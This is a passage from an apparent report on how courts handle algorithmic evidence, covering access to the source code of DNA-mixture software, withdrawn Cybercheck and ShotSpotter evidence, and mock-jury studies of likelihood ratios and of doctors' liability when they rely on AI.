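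Judges can misread the statistic too. The New York court wrote that it was 170 quintillion times more probable that the defendant was a contributor than that an unrelated person was. But the ratio compares how probable the DNA result is under each of those hypotheses, not how probable the hypotheses themselves are. The New Jersey court made the same mistake in its definition.

### Why Pickett got the code and Wakefield did not

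Police arrested Pickett in Jersey City in 2017 after a fatal shooting. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver whose DNA was unsuitable for ordinary analysis. His lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before cross-examining Perlin at the hearing on whether to admit this evidence. The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and reversed the decision.

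The court held that a defendant facing novel DNA software is entitled to the code and development records under a protective order if he shows a particular need for them. The trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else unusual about the case. Pickett met this test largely because Adams had filed a 24-page declaration explaining what he needed and why.

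The prosecution had cited 36 validation studies. The judges found that only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Perlin had written six of those and given professional guidance on the seventh. They also found that eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of the code. They called this line of authority a "house of cards," noting that many of the courts had relied on an early Pennsylvania ruling that accepted Perlin's assurances.

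John Wakefield was convicted of a 2010 strangling. His lawyers demanded Cybergenetics' code in 2014, and the prosecution replied that it did not have it. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the conviction. New York's discovery statute at the time did not cover material that only Cybergenetics held, and his lawyers had not followed up with a motion showing a particular need. They also called no expert at the admissibility hearing. Some of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from what the lawyers did.

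Both courts applied the Frye legal standard, but they also disagreed about which fields had to accept the program. The New York majority looked to forensic DNA specialists, who had about 25 validation studies to go on, and treated whether the code worked as intended as a separate issue. The New Jersey court held that computer science was also a relevant field, and it was persuaded that computer scientists would not accept a program without examining its code. Once a court includes computer science, secret code becomes an obstacle to admission.

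Wakefield also invoked his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. He claimed that the program was his real accuser and that Perlin was only repeating its conclusions. The court answered that source code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined" and that Wakefield had been able to question Perlin.

Judge Jenny Rivera agreed with the result only because the other evidence was overwhelming. She compared publishing TrueAllele's equations without its code to a student pointing to the right formula and giving an answer without showing any work. She added that a teacher can at least check the student's answer, while a DNA mixture has no agreed correct answer. She suggested a protective order for a future case, and New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes whether such an order is available as an open question.

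Rivera's point about answers and a similar passage in *Pickett* both need a qualification. There is no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's number, but a laboratory that mixes its own samples knows who contributed to them and can check whether the ratios are roughly the right size. If the program's probabilities are correct, the ratio for non-contributors averages no more than 1, so no more than one non-contributor in *x* should get a ratio of *x* or higher. If a program gives one non-contributor in fifty a ratio above 1,000, the laboratory can tell without seeing the code that the program is badly wrong.

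The check doesn't work for very large ratios, because testing a ratio of 170 quintillion would take far more strangers than there are people on earth. For such a figure, a court is trusting the program's equations and their implementation, and reading the code helps verify the implementation.

### What reviewers found in the Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed its own DNA-mixture program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and prosecutors used its results in thousands of cases. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge enforced a subpoena for it. Adams then examined the code, and the news organisation ProPublica later obtained an order releasing it to the public.

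Reviewers found an undocumented function in FST that removed a location from the calculation, without notifying the user, when a sum of genetic frequencies exceeded 0.97. The effect could be large because such programs multiply the ratios from each location. Suppose three locations give ratios of 20, 50 and 0.01. The combined ratio is 10, which is weak evidence against the suspect. Dropping the third location raises it to 1,000, while dropping the second lowers it to 0.2, which favours the suspect. The Appellate Division wrote that FST had overstated the likelihood of guilt, though its account relies mainly on defence-side briefs and articles. The medical examiner's office announced that it would phase the program out.

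FST had been through several validation studies. A law review article by Steven Bellovin and colleagues, which the court cites, suggests that the function was added to the code after one of these studies had ended. If so, the study's results applied to a version that the city no longer used. The technology policy group Upturn raised the same concern about TrueAllele, because the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution had cited. Repeating the tests after each change would help, but someone has to know about a change to design a test for it, and FST's users did not know about the added function.

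Validation measures how often a program is right on the samples tested, while inspection can show that the program departs from its published description. Such a departure may have little effect on the average error rate but still matter a great deal to one defendant.

STRmix is a weaker example of a program whose errors came to light through code review. The *Pickett* court cited it as one, but acknowledged that testing had detected the errors first. Only FST is a good argument for opening the code, since the STRmix errors are instead a reason to test a program thoroughly. STRmix (2021) disputed several statements made about its software in the case.

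### Access to everything except the code

The most recent appellate ruling on TrueAllele favours testing the software over inspecting its code. Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his having left DNA on the gun. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the evidence was admissible under Daubert and that the defence was not entitled to TrueAllele's code.

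Anderson's lawyers had also received the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles to test on it, and a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes. The court thought this was enough for them to show whether the program worked as described, and refused to allow a "fishing expedition" through the code. It added that Daubert is a test for admitting evidence, not a means of obtaining discovery.

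This is better access than Wakefield had, and for some purposes it is more useful than reading the code. An expert with a working copy can change the assumed number of contributors, or run the same sample ten times and see how much the result varies. But the court relied on the defence's opportunity to run tests, not on the results of any defence tests.

The court was less careful with the numbers. The prosecution's expert put the chance of a false match at about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can have counted errors that rare, so the figure must be a projection from a statistical model. The court was also reassured that five other programs had produced "similar" ratios. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article from TrueAllele's developer, lists those ratios as ranging from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five pointed towards Anderson, and the two most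 powerful programs came close to TrueAllele's figure, but the highest ratio is ten billion times the lowest. Presumably most of that gap comes from how much of the data each program uses, not from bugs, so a juror would need the experts to explain their assumptions more than their code.

The defence cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. That average does not show whether any of the errors affects a likelihood ratio, and the defence had little chance of finding out without the code. After losing the motion in the trial court, Anderson pleaded guilty and kept only his right to appeal.

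### Evidence that prosecutors withdrew

When the opposing side asks how a tool works, the tool's output is sometimes kept out of court before any judge rules on its reliability. Cybercheck, a product of the Canadian company Global Intelligence, searches public online data and reports that a suspect's devices were near a crime scene. NBC News reported in 2024 that an Ohio judge had blocked a Cybercheck report after the company's founder refused to disclose the tool's method, and that a New York judge had excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable. Prosecutors have withdrawn Cybercheck reports in other cases after defence lawyers challenged them.

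ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire, and human analysts review what the software classifies as a shot. Chicago prosecutors relied on it when they charged Michael Williams with shooting a passenger in his car in 2020. His lawyers asked for a hearing on the technology's reliability. They argued that the software had first labelled the sound a firework, that an analyst had changed the label to a gunshot, and that the reported location had later changed. The company denied altering evidence. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence and had the case dismissed for insufficient evidence in July 2021, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

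When prosecutors withdraw evidence from a tool, they help the defendant but leave other defendants with no ruling to cite. The withdrawal does not prove that the tool was wrong, since a prosecutor may drop evidence to save time or to protect a supplier's secrets. The police can keep using the tool to find suspects. But a product that prosecutors will not defend at a hearing is worth much less to a company that sells to them.

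### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In civil cases, relevance can limit access to a model even where secrecy does not. Patients' families and others filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool for managing care after a hospital stay. They allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to deny coverage for care in nursing facilities. Most of the claims that survived early motions are contract claims, based on UnitedHealth documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

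*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March, gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how the tool works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company also had to name the tool's developers, hand over records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and disclose projected savings on this type of care. Most of these documents would go back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after.

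But the judge refused to order production of the tool's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That makes sense if the question is whether a doctor made the decision, since emails and staff targets are better evidence of that than code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn much more about why UnitedHealth wanted nH Predict than about whether its predictions were any good. They would have had a stronger case for seeing the code and data if their surviving claims had depended on the tool's accuracy.

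In May, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth amend its answer, moved the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing experts to 14 October and required both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the trial date may slip. The amendment adds a defence based on regulated rates. The plaintiffs argued in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026) that it came more than a year late. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, counts the forced disclosure of internal information among the main developments so far.

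### Why lawyers often don't use the access they have

A party that wins an order to inspect a model still needs people who can review it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 17 people who work in US public defence about software such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and DNA-mixture programs. The interviewees had trouble finding out how the tools were developed and used, and finding experts who understood them. They also had to persuade judges and jurors who tended to accept the software's results uncritically. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but the court records above contain examples of most of them.

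Pickett's expert, Adams, had already reviewed the code of both STRmix and FST, and many organisations filed briefs supporting Pickett. Few defendants have that much help. A public defender with a heavy caseload may reasonably decide that a week spent on an alibi witness will help the client more than a week spent subpoenaing code that nobody in the office can read. A vendor can therefore agree to inspection and still face very little of it, especially if each defendant has to negotiate a separate order and find a separate expert.

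### Source code and trained networks

The reviewers of FST could find the rule about 0.97 because a programmer had written it into the code. TrueAllele is more complicated, and its lawyers and critics sometimes call it artificial intelligence, but people wrote its equations too. An expert with enough time can compare the code with the published method.

A trained neural network also has source code, but most of it defines the network's layers and how training adjusts its weights. The same code trained on different photographs produces a different face-matching program. If the network has learned to rely too much on a hairline, the code won't contain that rule, and reading the weights probably wouldn't reveal it either, as with the tuberculosis program and its portable X-ray machines.

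For a network, the opposing expert therefore needs to request the trained weights of the version used in the case, information about the training data and, above all, a working copy to test. The access that Anderson's lawyers had would be more useful than the code that Pickett won access to. Vendors will have a stronger argument for secrecy, since anyone who copies the weights has more or less copied the product, and the training data may include other people's private records. A judge can address much of that concern by keeping the model on the vendor's computer, as long as the expert can run any test on it and take away the results.

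## Do jurors understand algorithmic evidence, and does explaining it help?

Mock jurors can usually tell which side algorithmic evidence favours, but they are poor at judging its strength, and experts' explanations have so far helped very little. Most of the research concerns forensic statistics rather than machine learning, and most participants only read about an invented case.

### Comprehension and persuasion

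A juror understands a match score if she can say what it means and what follows from it, and she is persuaded by it if it changes her verdict. She might convict without understanding the score because the computer sounded impressive, or understand it perfectly and still acquit because she distrusts the laboratory. According to *How Mock Jury Research Reveals Whether Jurors Understand Complex Technical Evidence*, a web page from the mock juror recruiting company Nelson Recruiting, a panel can reach a verdict without understanding how an AI model made its decision.

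Experts also sometimes confuse persuasiveness with accuracy. A judge interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* recalled asking a firearms examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero, because "I've never testified in a case in which the defendant wasn't convicted."

Researchers measure persuasion by asking mock jurors for a verdict, a probability of guilt or a rating of the expert. In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors in a murder case gave a verdict, rated the DNA expert and reported how satisfied they were with the explanation. Satisfaction is better treated as a measure of persuasion than of comprehension, since people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

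Comprehension is harder to measure. The simplest way is to ask jurors how well they understood the evidence, but they may not know. It is better to ask them questions that have right answers, or to check whether the evidence changed their beliefs as much as it should have.

### A bullet-matching algorithm and 569 mock jurors

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) tested reactions to a program that helps decide whether the same gun fired two bullets. The spiral ridges inside a gun barrel scratch each bullet, and examiners normally compare the scratches by eye under a microscope. The program scans the scratches in three dimensions and reduces them to profiles. It then compares the profiles using a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the results of many decision trees, and produces a match score between 0 (different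 guns) and 1 (the same gun).

Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence against the defendant, Richard Cole, was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in a car. The researchers varied three things: the examiner's conclusion (a match, no match or inconclusive), whether the program was also used, and whether the testimony included pictures. This gave twelve versions of the case (3 x 2 x 2). When the program was used, its result always agreed with the examiner's, and one of its developers testified about how it worked and its limits. Of the 591 people who finished, 569 passed the attention checks.

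| Examiner's conclusion | Match score, in versions with the program | Jurors who would convict, all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 0.989 | 112 of 182 (62%) |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| Different gun | 0.034 | 10 of 196 (5%) |

The verdicts were sensible, and many jurors noticed that a match with the gun did not prove that Cole had fired it. On average, those who would acquit him despite a match saw a 76 percent chance that the gun was used but only a 60 percent chance that he committed the crime. The researchers had worried that jurors would mistake the match score for a probability of guilt, but they found no sign of this.

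The ratings of the evidence were much less informative. Of the 569 jurors, 508 rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale. Ratings of credibility and of how scientific the evidence was clustered in the same way. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression and compare it to an exam with an average mark of 95, which cannot separate the excellent students from the fairly good ones.

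A juror who already considers the examiner "extremely reliable" cannot give a higher rating if the program or the pictures impress her further. So the groups' similar ratings may mean that the explanation had no effect, or that it had an effect the scale could not measure. Every juror who heard about the program also heard its developer explain it, so the study cannot show how jurors would have reacted to an unexplained match score. The pictures were the only part of the explanation that varied between groups.

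One result suggests that jurors found the program harder to follow. Among those who heard about both methods, 81 percent rated their own understanding of the examiner's comparison in the top two of five levels, against 61 percent for the program. The researchers suspect that mathematical terms put people off even when the explanation is not very technical. But nobody tested whether the jurors' ratings matched what they actually understood.

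Rogers and Vanderplas proposed making the case less one-sided, for example with tougher cross-examination about error rates, so that ratings would move towards the middle of the scale. Rogers then compared other ways of asking the question, including bets on the defendant's guilt, numerical chances and a choice between guilty and not guilty. She also analysed the notes jurors typed while reading, to see which parts of the testimony they thought worth recording.

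### The prosecutor's fallacy

Studies of likelihood ratios offer a better test of comprehension, because there is a correct amount by which a ratio should change a juror's mind:

*odds after the evidence* = *odds before the evidence* × *likelihood ratio*

Suppose a program compares a threatening phone call with a recording of the defendant's voice and reports a likelihood ratio of 3,000 in favour of the defendant being the caller. The other evidence shows only that the caller was one of 6,001 men in the town, including the defendant. Before the voice comparison, the odds that he was the caller are 1 to 6,000. Multiplying by 3,000 gives odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one in three.

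Counting people gives the same answer. If the program always matches the true caller and matches one stranger in 3,000, it should match about two of the other 6,000 men. The defendant is then one of about three men who match.

A juror commits the prosecutor's fallacy if she treats the ratio as the odds that the defendant was the caller. She would ignore the 6,000 other men and put those odds at 3,000 to 1, a probability of 99.97 percent. The New York and New Jersey appeals courts made this mistake when they described TrueAllele's results.

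Researchers can measure the weight a juror gave the evidence by asking for her odds before and after the testimony and dividing the second by the first. The result is her effective likelihood ratio. If her odds move from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600, she has treated a likelihood ratio of 3,000 as if it were about 10. The method can't distinguish correct reasoning from the fallacy when a juror starts at even odds, because both then lead to odds of 3,000 to 1.

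### How jurors respond to the numbers

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on the subject. Participants nearly always gave the evidence too little weight. When experts presented a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often below ten.

Larger ratios usually carried more weight, but perhaps only when they crossed a single threshold. In one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect, while ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 all had a similar, larger effect. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into weak and strong, with the boundary between 100 and 450. This is still a hypothesis, since most of the experiments tested only two values. If it is right, a juror would treat the ratio of 49 million in *Gissantaner* much like a ratio of 1,000.

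An earlier fingerprint study fits this fairly well. In *Comparing Categorical and Probabilistic Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett, Mitchell and Scurich (2018) gave a nationally representative sample a robbery case with either a flat statement that the prints matched or a statistical statement about the match. Strong statistical evidence had about the same effect as the flat statement. Weaker evidence lowered participants' estimates of how likely the defendant was to have left the prints, but participants did not otherwise distinguish between match strengths. Rogers and Vanderplas report that this research found no significant differences for ratios from 10 to 100,000.

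Jurors can reasonably give a huge likelihood ratio less than its face value. If a laboratory mixes up samples once in 500 cases, an innocent person has roughly that chance of a false match, so the evidence cannot be worth much more than 500, whatever the program calculates. Jurors do seem to reason this way. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors' beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering affected how much weight they gave to a DNA match. But to justify treating a ratio of a million as if it were ten, a juror would need to expect a mistake in about one case in ten.

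The type of evidence matters too. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, surveyed 897 people about fingerprints and an unfamiliar voice-comparison technique. Morrison and colleagues report that the same likelihood ratios led to more guilty verdicts when the evidence was a fingerprint. Jurors may therefore give a new AI tool less weight than a familiar method, even if the two perform equally well in tests.

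The wording of a statistic can have a larger effect than any of this. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA statistics. One group heard percentages, such as a 0.1 percent chance that the suspect would match by coincidence. The other heard frequencies, such as one person in 1,000, in language that drew attention to other people who would match (Newswise, *Conviction or Acquittal*). Times Higher Education reported that 56 percent of the first group thought the defendant was 99 percent likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10 percent of the second.

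Koehler's 2001 study also asked participants how many people in a population of 500,000 would match. At a rate of one in 1,000, the correct answer is 500. Rogers and Vanderplas report that 61 percent of those given a frequency got it right, but only 42 percent of those given a probability. The probability was more persuasive, but people understood it less well. A follow-up, *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, suggests that jurors take the possibility of a coincidence more seriously when they can easily imagine other people who would match. A prosecutor therefore has a reason to present the probability and a defence lawyer the frequency, and both would be accurate.

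### Does explaining the ratio help?

Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of an expert presenting a ratio of 30 or 3,000. For some of them, the expert also explained what a likelihood ratio means. After setting aside the ambiguous answers from people who started at even odds, the researchers could compare the two groups:

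| | With the explanation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the ratio its correct weight | 7 of 232 (3%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

The explanation may have helped a few people, but 97 percent of those who received it still did not give the ratio its correct weight. The difference in how often people committed the fallacy could easily be chance in groups of this size. Thompson and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding. In an earlier experiment reviewed by Morrison and colleagues, jurors received a chart for converting their initial beliefs into updated ones. The fallacy was about as common with the chart (9 percent) as without it (8 percent).

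The fallacy was much more common when researchers presented it to people. In one experiment, 93 percent of those who had seen numerical ratios failed to notice that a written statement containing it was wrong. Morrison and colleagues think many of them accepted wording that resembled the testimony. That may be a flaw in the test, but a lawyer's closing argument can also restate testimony in similar but mistaken words, and jurors who would not commit the fallacy on their own may still accept it.

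These experiments tested explanations of what a likelihood ratio means, not of how a program calculated it. A lender that switches to a simple scorecard can explain to a jury how it calculated a score, but these experiments do not show how much that would help.

### Disliking a machine's assessment without discounting it

Fine (2021), in *Publics’ Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments*, looked at machine learning more directly. In the first of two studies, 361 people read about a man convicted of setting fire to his former girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist had scanned the man's brain and rated him a low or high risk of reoffending, using either his own judgement or a machine learning program that analysed the scans.

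On a nine-point scale, people rated the program less ethical than the expert's judgement (3.75 against 4.48) and were less willing to see courts use it (3.75 against 4.24). The thesis gives the same test statistic for both differences, probably by mistake, and the second difference is less certain. People found the program's assessment about as believable and accurate as the expert's, and they recommended about the same punishment with either one.

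That last result is weaker than it looks. The punishment hardly depended on whether the assessment rated the man low or high risk, so people relied too little on either method for the comparison to show much. They found the assessment much more believable when it rated him high risk (5.54 against 3.64), which matched what most of them already thought about an arsonist.

In the second study, 447 people made bail judgements with the help of an expert, a checklist or a machine learning program, after Fine told them that all three were 90 percent accurate. They again objected to the program on ethical grounds, but their decisions again did not reflect the objection. Judges usually decide bail, so neither study directly concerns juries. But a lawyer who asks mock jurors only whether they like an algorithm could easily overestimate how much their dislike will affect the verdict.

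Some newer experiments on AI in court measure things other than comprehension. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had 199 mock jurors divide fault for an injury, and a third of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked 136 adults to tell real evidence photographs from AI-generated ones. *Hypothetical Courtroom* varied whether an expert witness had used AI and measured the effect on the expert's credibility and the verdict.

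### What may help jurors

Real jurors have some help that people reading a transcript alone do not. In Arizona, they can submit questions to witnesses during the trial. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied fifty civil trials there, and Hans reports that jurors asked experts 257 questions. Fewer than 6 percent were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Experts can also learn from such questions what the jury has misunderstood while there is still time to correct it.

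Deliberation also helps. Hans and her colleagues tested mock jurors on a type of DNA evidence before and after they discussed it. Those with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from the discussion. In recordings of the Arizona juries, members who seemed to understand the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence. For evidence from a neural network, this works well as long as the members who seem to understand the network are not mistaken about it.

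Opposing experts have had mixed results. In one experiment that Hans describes, an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert's research, but they became as sceptical of good research as of bad. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) tested three kinds of rebuttal to fingerprint evidence on 1,716 adults. By Hans's account, a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's evidence by testifying that the print in the case was too poor to use or that it excluded the defendant, but explaining the general risk of error was less effective. This is a problem for a defendant without access to the program used against him, because his expert may have only general criticisms to offer. In a later study, though, testimony about the limits of firearms research did reduce the effect of a prosecution examiner.

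Hans also recommends note-taking and tutorials. The title of *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* reports a benefit from one kind of tutorial. Experts can reduce some misunderstandings more simply, by changing how they express the strength of the evidence. When an expert says that the evidence gives "weak support" to the prosecution, many people take it as support for the defence. In one experiment in Morrison and colleagues' review, 64 percent of participants did so. The figure fell to 32 percent when participants saw the whole scale of phrases with the range of likelihood ratios each covers, and to 13 percent when they were given only the number.

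### From online transcripts to real juries

Rogers and Vanderplas list several ways their participants differed from a jury. The participants were online volunteers, who may not represent the people courts call for jury service, and they did not go through jury selection. They read about one piece of evidence rather than a whole trial, and they decided alone. Rogers and Vanderplas also suspected that some participants could not tell which side a witness was testifying for, because the transcript marked speakers only as "Q" and "A".

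Research on real juries is more reassuring. In a 1966 study, judges agreed with 78 percent of jury verdicts, in civil and criminal cases alike. Later work found that disagreement was no more common in complex trials. Richard Lempert examined thirteen complex jury trials and considered eleven of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one he rated lower, the jury overcompensated some asbestos victims, but the defence had called no witness to explain that the disease does not always get worse.

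Jurors who agree with a judge may still misunderstand the evidence, since judges misread likelihood ratios too. But jurors may not need to follow everything. Lempert describes a trade secrets case in which the chemistry seemed to baffle the jury, yet all but one of the jurors favoured a sensible verdict. Jurors may also be able to decide a dispute like Dana Reyes's sensibly without fully understanding the lender's model, because the dispute depends more on the lender's honesty than on the model's details. They would have more trouble when the model's number is the main evidence, as in many DNA cases.

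### What trial consultants tell lawyers

Lawyers cannot wait for better experiments, so many rely on consultants, whose advice is professional opinion and who have services to sell. *Demystifying Generative AI for the Modern Juror* (Madon, 2025), written with the jury consultant Elizabeth Babbitt, tells lawyers to expect overloaded jurors to fall back on familiar ideas. It predicts that some will assume a computer cannot be wrong, and others will suspect a company of deliberately hiding a harmful algorithm. A panel summary from the Cyberjustice Laboratory similarly predicts that jurors may either trust AI output too much or dismiss it. The experiments on bullets and risk scores do not clearly support either prediction, although neither experiment was a very sensitive test.

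Madon and Babbitt recommend breaking an explanation into parts, limiting each slide to three elements and using one analogy throughout the trial. Their example is a copyright case in which the defence compares its AI tool to an art student who visits a museum, learns general principles and then paints something new. They advise the witness to return to this analogy if jurors look lost, instead of trying another explanation.

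The analogy is easy to follow, but it assumes an answer to whether the model learned general patterns or stored particular works, which the parties may be disputing. It also fits poorly with the consultants' own warning that jurors should not think of AI as conscious. A juror who finds the analogy convincing has learned the defence's position, but may know no more about the model than before. Madon and Babbitt do tell lawyers to be careful about the difference between educating jurors and persuading them. Nelson Recruiting suggests checking for the problem in advance by having mock trials track jurors' reasoning as well as their verdicts, though a client that mainly wants to win may look only at the verdicts.

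## How do jurors assign fault when a professional relied on AI?

Mock jurors tend to blame a doctor more for overruling an AI system that turns out to be right than for following one that turns out to be wrong. They are more lenient if they learn how often the system makes mistakes, or that the doctor looked at the scan before seeing the system's answer. Medicine has the best experiments on the question, but the researchers did not vary whether anyone could explain the model.

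### One chemotherapy dose, four versions

A US malpractice case often depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have. Because the law has traditionally favoured standard care, some legal scholars warned that doctors would be afraid to take unusual advice from AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults shared the law's preference for standard care.

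Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a program called Oncology-AI. The program recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

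Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with US and German adults. They also recruited German physicians, because German courts have no lay jury for such cases and rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. After exclusions, the first study had 1,356 participants and the second had 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

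| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints the second figure for German physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

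In the 2020 results, following the AI raised jurors' ratings of a doctor by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. The standard dose, for example, scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it and 4.55 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. Giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one had a smaller effect, raising ratings by 0.68 points whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Contrary to the warning, a doctor whom the AI advised to give the nonstandard dose did not gain by rejecting that advice.

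Tobia and colleagues found that ratings did not split into two clusters when considerations about the AI and standard care conflicted. The ratings should have split that way if the averages had combined one group that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care.

The US ratings from 2023 have the same order, and rejecting standard advice again came last. But the effect of following the AI fell by about two thirds, to 0.42 points, and the effect of giving the standard dose fell to 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern survived a period of rapid change in attitudes to AI, but the smaller effect of following the AI matters at least as much to a lawyer estimating a client's risk. The second study worded its question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes.

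Tacconelli and colleagues also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test counted any difference below half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points here, as negligible. That exceeds the entire gap between the best and worst US ratings in 2023, so a finding of equivalence means little by itself. The estimated difference is more useful. Ratings were 0.13 points higher for accepting the advice, with a plausible range from 0.1 points lower to 0.36 points higher.

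The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they too preferred doctors who followed the AI. Whether a doctor gave standard care had only a small effect on the physicians' judgments, and in a sample of 248 that effect could be chance. German laypeople gave somewhat more weight to standard care than to the AI. A legal system that relies on experts may therefore put as much pressure on doctors to follow AI as one that relies on juries.

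Hindsight probably explains part of these results. When a doctor rejects an AI's advice and the patient suffers, the reader can infer that the advice was right. But real jurors also know how the treatment turned out, so a real defendant would face the same problem.

### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment.

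Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case without AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent did, though with five groups of this size the difference could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

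These figures do not show that buying an AI system increases a hospital's total liability. The system raises the risk of liability by about 18 percentage points for each missed bleed that it flagged, and perhaps lowers it by 6 points for each one it also missed. On those numbers, the hospital's average risk per missed bleed rises if the AI flagged more than a quarter of the missed bleeds. But a radiologist who takes flags seriously should miss fewer bleeds, so there should be fewer lawsuits of this kind.

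Bernstein's team also told some participants the program's error rates. When the AI had missed the bleed too, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of scans it cleared that did contain a bleed) reduced support for the patient from half to one-third. That reaction is reasonable if the program seldom misses a bleed, because one that it did miss was probably hard to see. If the program misses many, its agreement with the radiologist is a much weaker reason to excuse the radiologist.

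A radiologist who overruled the AI needs a different figure, the share of its flags that are false alarms. Without it, a juror who hears only about the one bleed the radiologist missed cannot know how often the flags are wrong. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans, of which 200 show a bleed. It flags 190 of these and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 normal scans. Then 490 of its 680 flags, or 72 percent, are false alarms, and a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right.

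Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The result is still encouraging because a simple error rate changed jurors' judgement, even though jurors handle likelihood ratios poorly.

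### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall then used the brain bleed case to test the effect of the radiologist's routine. In that case, doctors had given the patient a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care news site. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* summarises the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026.

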